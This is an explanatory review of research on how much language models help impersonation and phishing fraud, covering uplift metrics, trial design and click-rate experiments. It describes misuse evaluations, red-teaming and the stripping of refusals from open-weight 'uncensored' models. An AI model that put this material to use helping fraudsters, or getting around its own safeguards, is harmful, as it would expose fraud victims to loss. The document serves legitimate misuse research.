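# Measuring how much language models help impersonation and fraud

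## How does impersonation fraud work, and where could a language model help?

In impersonation fraud, a criminal steals by pretending to be someone the victim trusts or feels bound to obey, such as a bank, a manager, a supplier or a grandchild. This kind of fraud is far older than email, but many current forms rely on written messages. Since late 2022 the public has had easy access to language models, AI systems that reply to text with text and can write a fluent letter in seconds. Governments, police forces and the companies that build the models want to know whether a fraudster with a model steals more, or steals more easily, than the same fraudster without one. That depends largely on which parts of a fraud are hard without a model.

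### The main types of fraud

Phishing is the broadest term. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts the complaints that victims of online crime send to the bureau, defines it in its glossary as unsolicited emails, texts and phone calls, supposedly from a legitimate company, that request personal details, financial details or passwords. In a typical case, thousands of people receive the same notice about an undelivered parcel, with a link to a page that collects card numbers. Spear phishing is tailored to its target. For example, a historian might receive an invitation to a conference on the period she studies, with a registration link that leads to a fake login page.

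In business email compromise, someone poses as a manager, colleague or supplier by email to obtain a payment or data. For example, a bookkeeper may receive what looks like a regular supplier's invoice with a new account number. An older FBI explainer, *Business Email Compromise*, also describes an email in which a chief executive appears to ask her assistant to buy gift cards and send her the serial numbers, and one that gives a homebuyer false instructions for wiring a down payment. The criminal may break into a mailbox or, despite the crime's name, write from an address that looks right. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) lists five forms of the attack, four of which rely on impersonation and one on a taken-over account. It counts an attack as successful when someone in an organisation acts on a deceptive email and the organisation loses money,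 data or access that would have stayed safe if the recipient had done nothing.

In a romance scam, the criminal meets someone through a dating site under a false identity, builds trust over weeks or months and then asks for money. A widower might pay for emergency surgery for a woman he has only ever messaged. Voice phishing takes place over the phone, as when a grandmother hears what sounds like her grandson asking for bail. Software that clones a voice from recordings has made such calls more convincing. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. A language model can write the script for these calls, but other software produces the voice.

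These categories overlap. A phishing email often gives a criminal access to the mailbox they then use for business email compromise, but the FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type, so its tables separate crimes that one person may commit in the same week.

### One fraud from start to finish

Suppose that Calder Homes, a fictional building firm with sixty employees, buys its timber from Northgate, also fictional. A fraudster wants to steal Calder's next payment to Northgate.

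He first has to choose Calder as his target. Trend Micro's *Security 101*, an explainer from a computer security company, describes fraudsters who look for moments to exploit, such as when a firm has a new finance chief, executives away on a trip or an investor call coming up. This takes hours of reading and hardly any writing. A model connected to a search engine can shorten the reading, but a patient person can find the same information with the search engine alone.

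Next he needs to know who approves payments. Calder's website names the finance director, and a networking site lists Dana, who handles the accounts. Neither site shows that Northgate bills on the twentieth of the month, or for roughly how much, or that Dana pays sums below a certain limit without a second signature. Those details are in private correspondence, so he sends a phishing email to a salesman at Northgate, gets the password to the salesman's mailbox and reads the mail for three weeks. The phishing email was the only step where the writing was the hard part. The rest takes access and patience, although a model could sort and summarise the stolen mail.

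The fraudster then emails Dana in Northgate's name with new bank details. A language model might help him write this email if he wrote poor English and had no mailbox to work from. With the mailbox, he can copy existing material. *An application of cyberpsychology in business email compromise*, a 2020 study, recounts a real case in which the persuasive material came from the victim company, Unatrac. In April 2018, its chief financial officer typed his login into a fake Microsoft page. The intruders found tax filings and document templates in his account, and sent the company's finance department fake invoices with the proper logo and layout. They also changed his email settings to intercept messages among the finance staff, marked incoming mail as read and moved it to other folders so that he would not notice. The department made 15 payments totaling $11 million.

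Dana, however, is careful, and writes back to ask why the account has changed. If the fraudster had posed as her boss, he could have tried to forbid the question. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* describes criminals who pose as a superior to make staff act quickly or in secret. A timber merchant has no such authority over Dana, so the fraudster must answer. Writing is the hard part here, because the reply has to come soon, be consistent with everything Northgate has written before and sound like a salesman with nothing to hide. Dana may then ask four more questions. A model can draft such replies at any hour and for many victims at once. According to the trade site PPC Land, the FBI's account of AI in these crimes includes chat tools that produce official-sounding emails in the style of a chief executive, sometimes supported by a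 cloned voice on the telephone.

But Dana can also check the request outside the conversation. The FBI notice *Business Email Compromise* (2024) advises firms to verify any change of account details through a second channel. If she calls the number that Calder has had on file for Northgate for years, she will reach the real salesman, and the fraud will fail however well the messages are written. Even a cloned voice helps the fraudster only on a call that he places himself or has managed to divert.

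If she pays without ringing, the fraudster still needs an account to receive the money, and the fraud can fail here even after he has deceived everyone he needed to. One fraudster persuaded the city of Baltimore to change a regular contractor's bank details. He supplied all the documents the procedure called for, and city officials told The Baltimore Banner that the employees involved had broken no policy. But the receiving bank stopped the payment because the name on the account did not match the contractor's.

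Criminals therefore look for other people's accounts. The owners, known as money mules, do not always know that they are part of a fraud. In March 2025 a Missouri pensioner who was buying a property wired more than $1.3 million to a fake "title company" (a firm that handles the transfer of ownership). The FBI learned that the owner of the receiving account was himself the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, which had already frozen the account, alerted the bank in Oregon, which recalled the transfer.

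Speed matters a lot at this stage. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to stop transfers in 3,900 incidents of fraud of several kinds, and the banks froze 58% of the money at stake. That figure covers only the cases the team took up, so the share for all victims is probably lower. Even so, it shows that a fraudster who has convinced Dana may still end up with nothing. Text plays a small part in moving the money, except in recruiting mules, which is also done by deceiving people through messages.

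### Six stages as a map

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has divided fraud into stages to examine what a model might contribute to each. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) derived six stages from British fraud law and past incidents, and had police and policy specialists check them. The table shows these stages alongside the Calder case.

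| Stage | What the criminal does | In the Calder case | What a model might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decides on aims, method and victims; gathers tools | Settles on building firms and false supplier invoices | Compare methods, draft a plan |
| Reconnaissance | Collects information about targets and their weak points | Finds Dana's name; reads Northgate's mail | Search the web, summarise a mailbox |
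| Falsification | Imitates a trusted person, organisation, website or document | Prepares the invoice with new bank details | Write, translate, imitate a style |
| Engagement | Makes contact, builds rapport, gets the money or data | Writes to Dana and answers her doubts | Reply quickly and consistently |
| Evasion | Adapts so as to escape detection | Hides Dana's replies from the real salesman | Reword messages that filters block |
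| Scaling | Uses more routes to reach more targets | Tries the same scheme on forty other firms | Run many exchanges at once |

The importance of each stage depends on the crime. A romance scam is nearly all engagement, while a generic phishing campaign involves almost none after the first message and depends on scaling. The stages also don't follow a strict order, since scaling is more a way of doing the other stages in bulk than a step that comes after evasion.

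The institute chose stages at which criminals might look for information, and it has no separate stage for receiving and moving the money. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026), a conceptual paper without new data, proposes a chain of eight stages, the last of which includes hiding the proceeds. The institute's omission matters for measuring how much a model helps, because even if a model were excellent at all six of the institute's stages, the fraudster would still need a bank account in a plausible name.

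### Four forms of uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better, cheaper or faster someone does a task with a model than with the best means available without it. Those other means are the baseline, which is easy to set too low. A fraudster without a language model still has search engines, translation software and other people's invoices. He can also rent what he lacks. One FBI alert from 2025 lists web domains tied to LabHost, a platform that sold phishing as a service. Some gangs also have labour. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, which also depend on long conversations with victims, to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. A model that can write messages tirelessly offers such a gang less that is new than it would offer a man working alone.

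Uplift comes in four forms. A model may raise the success rate, so that a larger share of attempts ends in a payment. It may reduce the time or money each attempt takes. It may allow more attempts. And it may enable credible attempts by people who otherwise lack the language or the skill. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* covers most of these in its discussion of AI that accelerates, automates and scales crime and of lower barriers to criminal use.

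An invented example shows how a model can help a fraudster a lot without raising his success rate. He writes tailored emails by hand, and each takes him 24 minutes, so he sends 20 in an eight-hour day, or 100 in a working week. One in a hundred brings a payment. He then starts using a model, which cuts the time to three minutes an email, including a quick check. The model's emails are no better than his own and still succeed once in a hundred times, so an experiment comparing the two would find no uplift in the success rate. But if he keeps working full weeks, he now sends 800 emails a week instead of 100 and can expect eight payments instead of one.

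He may not get all eight payments, though. He needs 700 more people worth writing to, and the extra messages have to get past mail filters. If his mules can take only one payment a week, he can't collect the other seven, and the model's only benefit to him is that he earns a week's income from five hours' work. Making each attempt easier increases crime only as far as the steps that involve no writing can keep up.

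Access is harder to see in an example like this, because it concerns people who are absent from the baseline. Someone who writes no English sent no emails before, so they had no success rate to improve. A study that recruits skilled writers will miss that person. Citing earlier work, Mai and colleagues say that evaluations that look only at what models can do may also misjudge the risk, because they leave out cost, barriers to entry and scale. The offender in their own scenarios is a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, or an organised group.

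### Models and their safeguards

Fraudsters get this help only if the model produces what they ask for. Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Many current products can also search the web and operate other software over many steps with little supervision.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users ask and what the model answers, and use staff or software to watch accounts for signs of abuse. Fraud is difficult for all of these safeguards to catch. A request for bomb-making instructions is clearly suspicious, but honest firms send polite notes about a change of bank details every day. Whether such a note is fraudulent depends on who sends it and who controls the new account,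 and the model usually has no access to either fact.

An open-weight model removes part of the protection. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machine and alter it. No company sees the requests or can close the account, and a modest amount of further training can remove the model's refusals. Copies altered this way circulate as "uncensored" models. Of the fourteen models the institute tested, the two uncensored ones gave the most usable help. The models as a whole offered little to anyone who made no great effort to get around their safeguards.

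## How can uplift be measured?

Researchers can report uplift as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀, where p₁ is the share of attempts that succeed with the model and p₀ is the share that succeed at the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio because it has no unit, so it works for test scores as well as for tasks finished per hour. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it.

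### The choice of baseline

Suppose a model writes spear phishing emails to bookkeepers and 12% of the recipients click the link. The table compares this click rate with four invented baselines.

| Baseline | Click rate at baseline | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generic email sent to everyone | 3% | 9 points | 4 |
| Emails by a beginner with a search engine | 6% | 6 points | 2 |
| Emails by last year's model | 10% | 2 points | 1.2 |
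| Emails by a skilled human fraudster | 12% | 0 points | 1 |

The model quadruples the click rate or leaves it unchanged, depending on the row. The right row depends on who might use the model. Without it, a beginner would use a search engine, while an established gang can already call on a skilled writer. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to compare it with last year's, which criminals already have. The generic email is a poor baseline for most purposes because the model's email differs from it in tailoring as well as authorship, and a person could have done the tailoring. Extra groups help separate the effects of tailoring and authorship. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested 101 participants and compared ordinary scam emails with phishing emails written by a human, by a model, and by a model with human help.

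The difference and the ratio can also give opposite impressions. If payments rise from 1 to 3 per 10,000 messages, the ratio is 3 but the difference is only 0.02 percentage points. That difference hardly matters to someone who writes to fifty firms, but someone who sends a million messages can expect 200 more payments. Neither measure accounts for a change in the number of attempts. When the fraudster went from 100 emails a week to 800, the payment rate per email stayed the same, a ratio of 1, but expected payments rose eightfold.

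When nobody succeeds without the model, p₀ is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That interpretation fits a fraudster who writes no English and could not have tried before. In a small study, though, a zero may be due to chance. If a quarter of all beginners could do a task unaided, a group of ten would contain no successes about one time in eighteen.

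Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, an American research institute, has used it to mean any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute to mean help to people with bad intentions, and OpenAI to mean changes between versions of a model. In the paper's template, a properly limited claim specifies the people, the task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the comparison and the period. A claim such as "AI makes phishing four times as effective" omits most of these details.

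Evidence about fraud comes from five main sources: experiments on the targets of messages, experiments on would-be attackers, graded tests of what models write, simulated victims, and records of real crimes.

### Experiments on targets

In a target-side experiment, researchers randomly assign messages to people and count how many fall for each one. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in click rates can be attributed to the messages rather than to the people who received them. This is the most direct way to test whether a model's text deceives people. It does not show whether a beginner could have produced that text, because the researchers usually prompt the model themselves. It also shows how much time the model saved only if the researchers timed the work.

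A click also doesn't always lead to a loss. The victim still has to enter a password or approve a payment, and the criminal has to get the money out. Suppose a clumsy email to 1,000 people brings 50 clicks and 10 payments, and a polished one brings 100 clicks and 12 payments. Clicks double, but payments rise by only a fifth, because most of the extra clickers are wary and back out later. Some criminals may prefer the clumsy version. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most credulous people answer and the scammers don't waste time on anyone else. If he is right, an experiment that rewards convincing emails is measuring the wrong quality.

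Spam filters further complicate the count. Organisations that test their staff often whitelist the test emails, so the filter lets them through. Suppose generic emails and emails tailored by a model each fool 10% of the people who see them, but a working filter would stop half of the generic ones and a tenth of the tailored ones. Then 5% of all generic emails sent and 9% of all tailored ones would succeed, a ratio of 1.8. With whitelisting the ratio would be 1, which understates the model's uplift. Whitelisting can also overstate the uplift if the filter is better at catching the model's emails. A click rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of the emails sent or of those delivered.

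Results also depend on who takes part and what they are told. People who know that a fake email is coming read their mail more suspiciously, and people who volunteer for a university study are rarely typical victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams with 22 participants, mostly from a university, notes that they were probably more used to digital life than the people crime syndicates target. That would make the scam look less effective than it is. But the study also required participants to keep up a minimum of conversation, whereas many real targets drop out after the first few messages. These two errors have opposite effects, so researchers can't correct the result simply by raising or lowering it.

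### Ethical limits on deception

Researchers who study fraud cannot get fully informed consent, because telling participants about the deception would spoil the test. Ethics boards generally allow some deception when the risk is low and the researchers explain it afterwards. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reports that researchers in the romance study presented it to participants as a study of online friendship. Each participant spent a week texting two partners, and the researchers did not reveal until afterwards that one was a language model.

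The researchers stopped after seven days to limit the emotional attachment that participants might form, and used a harmless substitute for the theft. The study could therefore test whether a model gains someone's trust within a week, but not whether it can keep up a false identity for months or persuade a person to hand over their savings.

A more cautious method is to avoid live deception. *PhishGen* (2026), a study of fake websites built by models, showed participants only static screenshots, with the approval of an ethics board. The risk was small because participants could not enter their passwords. However, a person judging a page is more alert than one trying to use it, for example to track a parcel.

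Experiments on attackers may teach people to commit crimes and leave behind instructions that others can use. Researchers often respond by publishing less. Mai and colleagues, for example, give their fraud prompts and detailed grading rules only to verified researchers who ask for them. This is sensible, but it makes errors harder for outsiders to find.

### Experiments on attackers

In an attacker-side experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets a model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. This can show how much time a model saves and how much it helps beginners, neither of which a click rate measures.

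The clearest recent example is a RAND trial commissioned by the AI Security Institute, though it tested hacking rather than fraud. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants of different skill levels tried to break into computer systems between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading 2025 models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. The tasks formed three chains, each amounting to a complete attack.

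Most of the estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced them. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without a model. On the easiest chain, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests that the models helped them get started or stay motivated more than they helped with every later step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with a model and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these figures were not significant either. Comparing only finishers may also be unfair, despite the random assignment, because if the models helped some weaker participants finish, the finishers with a model are no longer similar to those without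 one.

The design would suit fraud, except that a fraudster's target is a person, whom researchers can't copy for every participant as they can a hacker's target machine. A full trial would need two sets of participants, some to write the messages and others to receive them, with random assignment in both sets. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public evaluations, none of which concerns fraud. Eight deal with chemical, biological or similar weapons, and one with hacking.

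A small trial, *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (Mishra and Varshney, 2025), comes closer. It randomly assigned 30 inexperienced students to work either with a model or with the internet but no AI. All 15 students with a model produced a phishing email and a matching web page, compared with 3 of the 15 without. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but its size is uncertain because 3 successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 48%. The trial shows that a model helped beginners make the materials, but the students never sent the emails, so it did not test whether the materials would deceive anyone. A real beginner could also have rented a finished page from a service like LabHost. No one appears to have published an attacker-side trial that follows a fraud from the choice of a victim to the payment.

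Future trials could borrow two features from research on other dangers. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If the model alone does as well as a person with a model, the person adds nothing, and a criminal could run many copies unattended. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates help with making a weapons plan from help with improving one. One group planned with a search engine and revised the plan with a model the next day, while another used the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The distinction matters for fraud because an experienced criminal already has a working invoice template and needs a model only to improve it.

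### Control groups, refusals and ageing results

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running such experiments. One pointed out that cheating is much easier than in a drug trial, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. A participant who is supposed to use only a search engine can open a chatbot in another window, which makes the measured uplift smaller. Some researchers suggest restricted laptops or blocked websites. Others would offer an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay and the researchers can exclude the data of those who do.

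It is also becoming harder to find people who will work without AI. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, cites a survey by the evaluation group METR in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they were holding back some tasks from a study because they did not want to do them without AI. The post proposes comparing people who have the newest model with people who have the previous one. This suits a decision about whether to release one model, but it can hide a large change over time. If each of five generations raises success by a fifth over the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, but success ends up about two and a half times as high as at the start.

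Refusals can also make uplift results hard to interpret. Half of the RAND participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. This is appropriate for a public chatbot whose safeguards hold, but it may understate what the model can do for someone who gets around them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests on chemical and biological dangers, notes that researchers who want to know a model's full ability may need a version without safeguards. Testing that version is more realistic for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals.

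Uplift also depends on how skilled people are at using models. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in people who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. A one-day trial measures uplift only before such practice, so it could underestimate the uplift to fraudsters, who can practice for as long as they like.

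Results also go out of date quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test that gave the RAND trial's challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. With simple instructions and almost no human help, models available in April 2026 solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours. The RAND trial was well run, but its finding of little uplift was out of date within a month of publication. The same could happen to any finding that language models give little help with fraud.

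### How many participants are enough?

Small studies often fail to detect real effects, so aeffect can exist even when a result is not statistically significant. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier hacking study at Meta in which 62 employees attempted one challenge without a model and then a similar one with it. The inexperienced half completed 22% more stages with the model and the experts completed 6% fewer, but results varied so much between people that neither change was significant. Everyone also used the model second, so any improvement might have come from practice.

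Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and that researchers should recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would worry them. They give a ratio of 5 as an example. That threshold may suit a weapon that someone might use once, but it is far too high for fraud, where a modest gain repeated over millions of messages means many more victims. Detecting a modest gain takes far more participants. If 5% of people click on the baseline email, a standard calculation gives about 80 people per group to detect a fivefold increase, but about 2,400 to detect a rise to 7.5%.

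*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stronger evidence for claims of a new effect: a result that chance alone would produce less than once in 200 experiments. In the example above, this would raise the required sample size to about 3,700 per group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the whole approach and recommends describing in detail how people use the AI, because regulators do not currently need a single yes or no. Description may be the most that researchers can manage in studies where a few people work for days or hold long conversations. Emails are cheap to send, so using only thirty people per group is harder to justify in an email experiment.

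### Tests without human victims

Much of the evidence about fraud comes from tests that involve no victims. In a red-team exercise, testers play the attacker and try to get harmful material out of a model. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that testers usually stop once they have it and rarely check what they could have done with a search engine. Rubric-graded tests are more systematic, because researchers put fixed requests to many models, score each answer on a written scale, and can repeat the test whenever a new model appears. But they are scoring only the text, and have to guess what a criminal would do with it. They may also guess at the baseline. When the AI Security Institute graded whether answers about fraud went beyond a web search, it relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find and did not have anyone run the searches.

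Researchers can also have a second model play the victim. Wan and colleagues generated detailed profiles of fictional people and had a model play each one. The models being tested then tried to persuade these victims to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. A grading model scored 250 conversations for each tested model. To check the scores, four people graded ten of the conversations per tested model, and their ratings agreed closely with the grading model's (a correlation of 0.89, where the maximum is 1).

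People and the grading model rated the attacker's persuasiveness similarly, but this agreement does not show that the simulated victims behaved like people. A real bookkeeper might ignore the message, ask a colleague or phone the supplier. Simulation can rank models quickly and without harming anyone, but a simulated success rate of 20% does not mean that the attacker would have fooled one real person in five.

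### Records of real crimes

Police reports and loss figures have the advantage of describing actual fraud. But fraudsters hide their methods, and UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* points out that reports do not always specify which model a criminal used or how well existing defences worked. There is also no control group, so if losses rise after a model is released, nobody can observe how much they would have risen without it.

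Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at the technology company Cisco, nevertheless use such records to question the value of capability tests. They argue that ability alone is a poor guide to risk, which also depends on how often criminals use the ability and how much harm follows. Mai and colleagues drew on this argument. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing complaints in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, although one would expect criminals to adopt model-written phishing emails quickly because they are cheap and take little skill. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the number of attacks.

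A test by Lukošiūtė and Swanda shows how much a model's ability and the risk it poses can differ. They asked three leading models of the time 100 technical questions of the kind a hacker might ask. The models answered about 90% of them and were right about half the time. The researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because the answers mainly sped up known techniques for people who already had some expertise.

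The point about bottlenecks is persuasive for mass phishing, which depends as much on web addresses and mail servers as on prose. It is weaker for romance scams, which consist mostly of conversation. The phishing counts are also weak evidence, because they include attacks whether or not they succeeded, and the authors acknowledge that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the new tools. The authors also consider the objection that broad capability tests give early warning of abilities that criminals do not yet use, but reply that researchers have limited time and should spend it on the most likely harms. However, complaint figures can't replace capability tests, because a new kind of fraud appears in the figures only after people have lost money.

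## Do mass phishing emails written by a model fool more people?

In generic phishing, the criminal writes one message and sends it unchanged to many people. A language model might improve that message, or help someone who couldn't otherwise write it. Several teams have tested the first possibility by sending harmless phishing emails, some written by people and some by models, and counting the clicks. The results range from far more clicks for the human-written emails to ten times as many for the model-written ones, but in most of the extreme results, the emails differed in more than who wrote them.

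### Early tests with GPT-4

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, recruited 112 people at Harvard University, told them to expect marketing emails and randomly divided them into four groups. Each group received an email offering a Starbucks gift card. The first group's email was an existing scam copied from the web. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote the second group's email. The researchers wrote the third group's by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message look credible, suit the recipient's life and work the way the recipient expects. They used the same rules to guide GPT-4 in writing the fourth group's email.

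The copied scam got clicks from 19% of everyone in its group, GPT-4's email from 30%, the combined email from 43% and the handwritten one from 69%. Each group had about 28 people, so the gap between the copied scam and GPT-4's email is about three people, which could easily be chance. The handwritten email's lead over GPT-4's is too large for that. But the handwritten email mentioned Harvard students, and GPT-4's did not name the university, although the researchers had asked for it. Some of the human advantage may therefore have come from one well-chosen detail, which the researchers later got from GPT-4 by adjusting the prompt.

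Heiding and colleagues also give higher figures, which leave out people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up message. With those people excluded, the click rate was 81% for the combined email and 79% for the handwritten one, and the researchers concluded that the combined approach did as well or better. The full count is the safer comparison, because the exclusion can only remove people who did not click, and it removed almost half of the combined group.

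Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 9,129 university employees, including student workers. "Lateral" phishing comes from inside the organisation, usually from an account that a criminal has taken over, so the test emails carried internal addresses and bypassed the spam filters. In one, a supervisor asked for details about professional development. Another invited staff to reserve glasses for a solar eclipse, and a third, from an unknown colleague, offered remote work.

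GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote a version of all three emails from identical prompts. The researchers then made small changes to the professional's versions to match the model's in sender, subject, urgency and personalisation. This matching makes the study the cleanest available test of wording, but it also removed any advantage the professional might have gained from a better idea.

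The professional's version of the supervisor's request drew clicks from 21.7% of recipients, and GPT-4's drew clicks from 21.3%. For the job offer, the rates were 4.5% and 4.8%. Only the eclipse emails differed clearly, at 6.7% for the professional and 10.3% for GPT-4. Over all three topics, the rates were 10.9% for the professional and 12.2% for GPT-4. Bethany and colleagues call this overall difference statistically significant, but by a standard two-sided test, chance would produce a difference at least as large about one time in fifteen. Without the eclipse emails, the overall rates are 13.1% for the professional and 13.0% for GPT-4.

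The eclipse result also comes from only one email by the model and one by a professional. Sending those two emails to 3,000 people measures precisely how they compare, but a second draft by the same professional might have beaten the model's email. To learn whether models write better phishing emails in general, researchers would need to test many emails from each on many recipients.

### Opposite results in two companies

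In spring 2024, Weinz and colleagues ran a larger experiment with emails that differed in topic. They sent test emails to staff at three companies based mainly in Central Europe: a small hospitality firm, a financial firm with about 1,500 employees and a manufacturer with more than 30,000. The comparison between human and model emails covers 36,699 recipients. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, lists the experiment among earlier work on generic phishing.

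About half of them received a notice, designed by the researchers, saying that their account was blocked until they set up multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. The rest received an invitation to a staff survey, written by the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers had given it the company's LinkedIn posts, press releases and, where available, employee reviews. The survey email was tailored to each company but not to individual recipients.

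At the financial firm, 21% of the people sent the survey email went to a fake login page, compared with 2% of those sent the human-designed notice. At the manufacturer, the notice had the higher rate, 5.3% against 2.8%. The comparison at the hospitality firm had only 39 recipients, too few to support a firm conclusion.

The model's email did ten times as well as the person's at the financial firm but half as well at the other company, and the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain that difference. A likelier explanation is that the financial firm's employees already used multi-factor authentication, so the person's email telling them to set it up made little sense to them. Weinz and colleagues declined to run a statistical comparison because the emails differed in too many ways. Their experiment does show that an email produced cheaply with an old model can be dangerous, since 59 of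 its 589 recipients at the financial firm submitted their passwords. But a person who had thought of the survey used in the model's email might have done just as well.

### Hoxhunt's contest between AI and human experts

The company Hoxhunt trains office workers by sending them simulated phishing emails. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports that AI has overtaken the company's human red teams, the specialists who write such attacks.

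In the first round, in 2023, people and ChatGPT wrote emails from the same prompt. According to Security Magazine, four pairs of emails went to 53,127 users. The click rate was 4.2% for the human emails and 2.9% for ChatGPT's.

For the rounds of November 2024 and March 2025, Hoxhunt built an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task with little supervision. The agent had facts about each recipient, such as their role and country, and either created a new attack or reworked one a person had written. Hoxhunt kept refining the model and its prompts. The agent sent 70,000 emails in each round. In November, its click rate was 2.1%, compared with 2.3% for the human teams. In March, its rate was 2.78% and the human teams' was 2.25%, a difference of about five clicks per thousand emails.

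Hoxhunt describes the whole series as a 55% improvement, because the AI went from 31% behind the human teams to 24% ahead. But the AI's own click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023. *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025), by an outside analyst at Osterman Research, points out that the click rate for human emails almost halved over the same period, and that all the recipients had received Hoxhunt's training. The AI therefore overtook the human teams because the human emails became less effective. Hoxhunt cautions that the 2023 click rates are a poor reference point for the later ones because its method changed. That is reasonable, but the same problem affects the 55% figure, which starts in 2023.

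The change between November and March is more informative. The agent's click rate rose by about a third, while the rate for human-written emails hardly moved. Each round had 70,000 emails, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a different mix of recipients or topics could have contributed. Hoxhunt does not report how many human-written emails it sent in these rounds, or whether it assigned recipients at random.

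Even if the lead is real, it can't be attributed to the quality of the writing alone, because the agent adapted its emails to the recipient's job and some of its successes began as human work. Hoxhunt also has a commercial interest in the result. *Fight AI with AI* advertises the same agent as part of Hoxhunt's training product, and the 2025 report urges firms to adopt the kind of training Hoxhunt sells.

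### Why the results differ

The table gives click rates as shares of all recipients, except in the last row, where Czybik and colleagues count only delivered emails. A ratio above 1 means the model's email did better.

| Experiment | Human email | Human click rate | Model click rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Copied scam | 19% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Heiding and colleagues | Written by expert rules | 69% | 30% | 0.4 |
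| Bethany and colleagues | Professional, same prompts | 10.9% | 12.2% | 1.1 |
| Weinz and colleagues, financial firm | Blocked account | 2.1% | 21.2% | 10 |
| Weinz and colleagues, manufacturer | Blocked account | 5.3% | 2.8% | 0.5 |
| Hoxhunt, 2023 | Red team, same prompt | 4.2% | 2.9% | 0.7 |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | Red team | 2.25% | 2.78% | 1.2 |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic emails | Password reset | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.9 |

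Much of the spread comes from the choice of human email, as the two Harvard rows show. Someone who sends mass phishing can try several emails and keep the one that gets the most clicks, so the best available human email is a more realistic baseline than an average one.

The recipients also differ between studies. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analysed more than 68,000 simulated phishing emails delivered at 36 organisations over three years and found large differences between industries. A click rate of 3% in one study and 30% in another is therefore weak evidence about which email was better. The Harvard participants had signed up to receive marketing emails, whereas Hoxhunt's users had practised spotting fakes.

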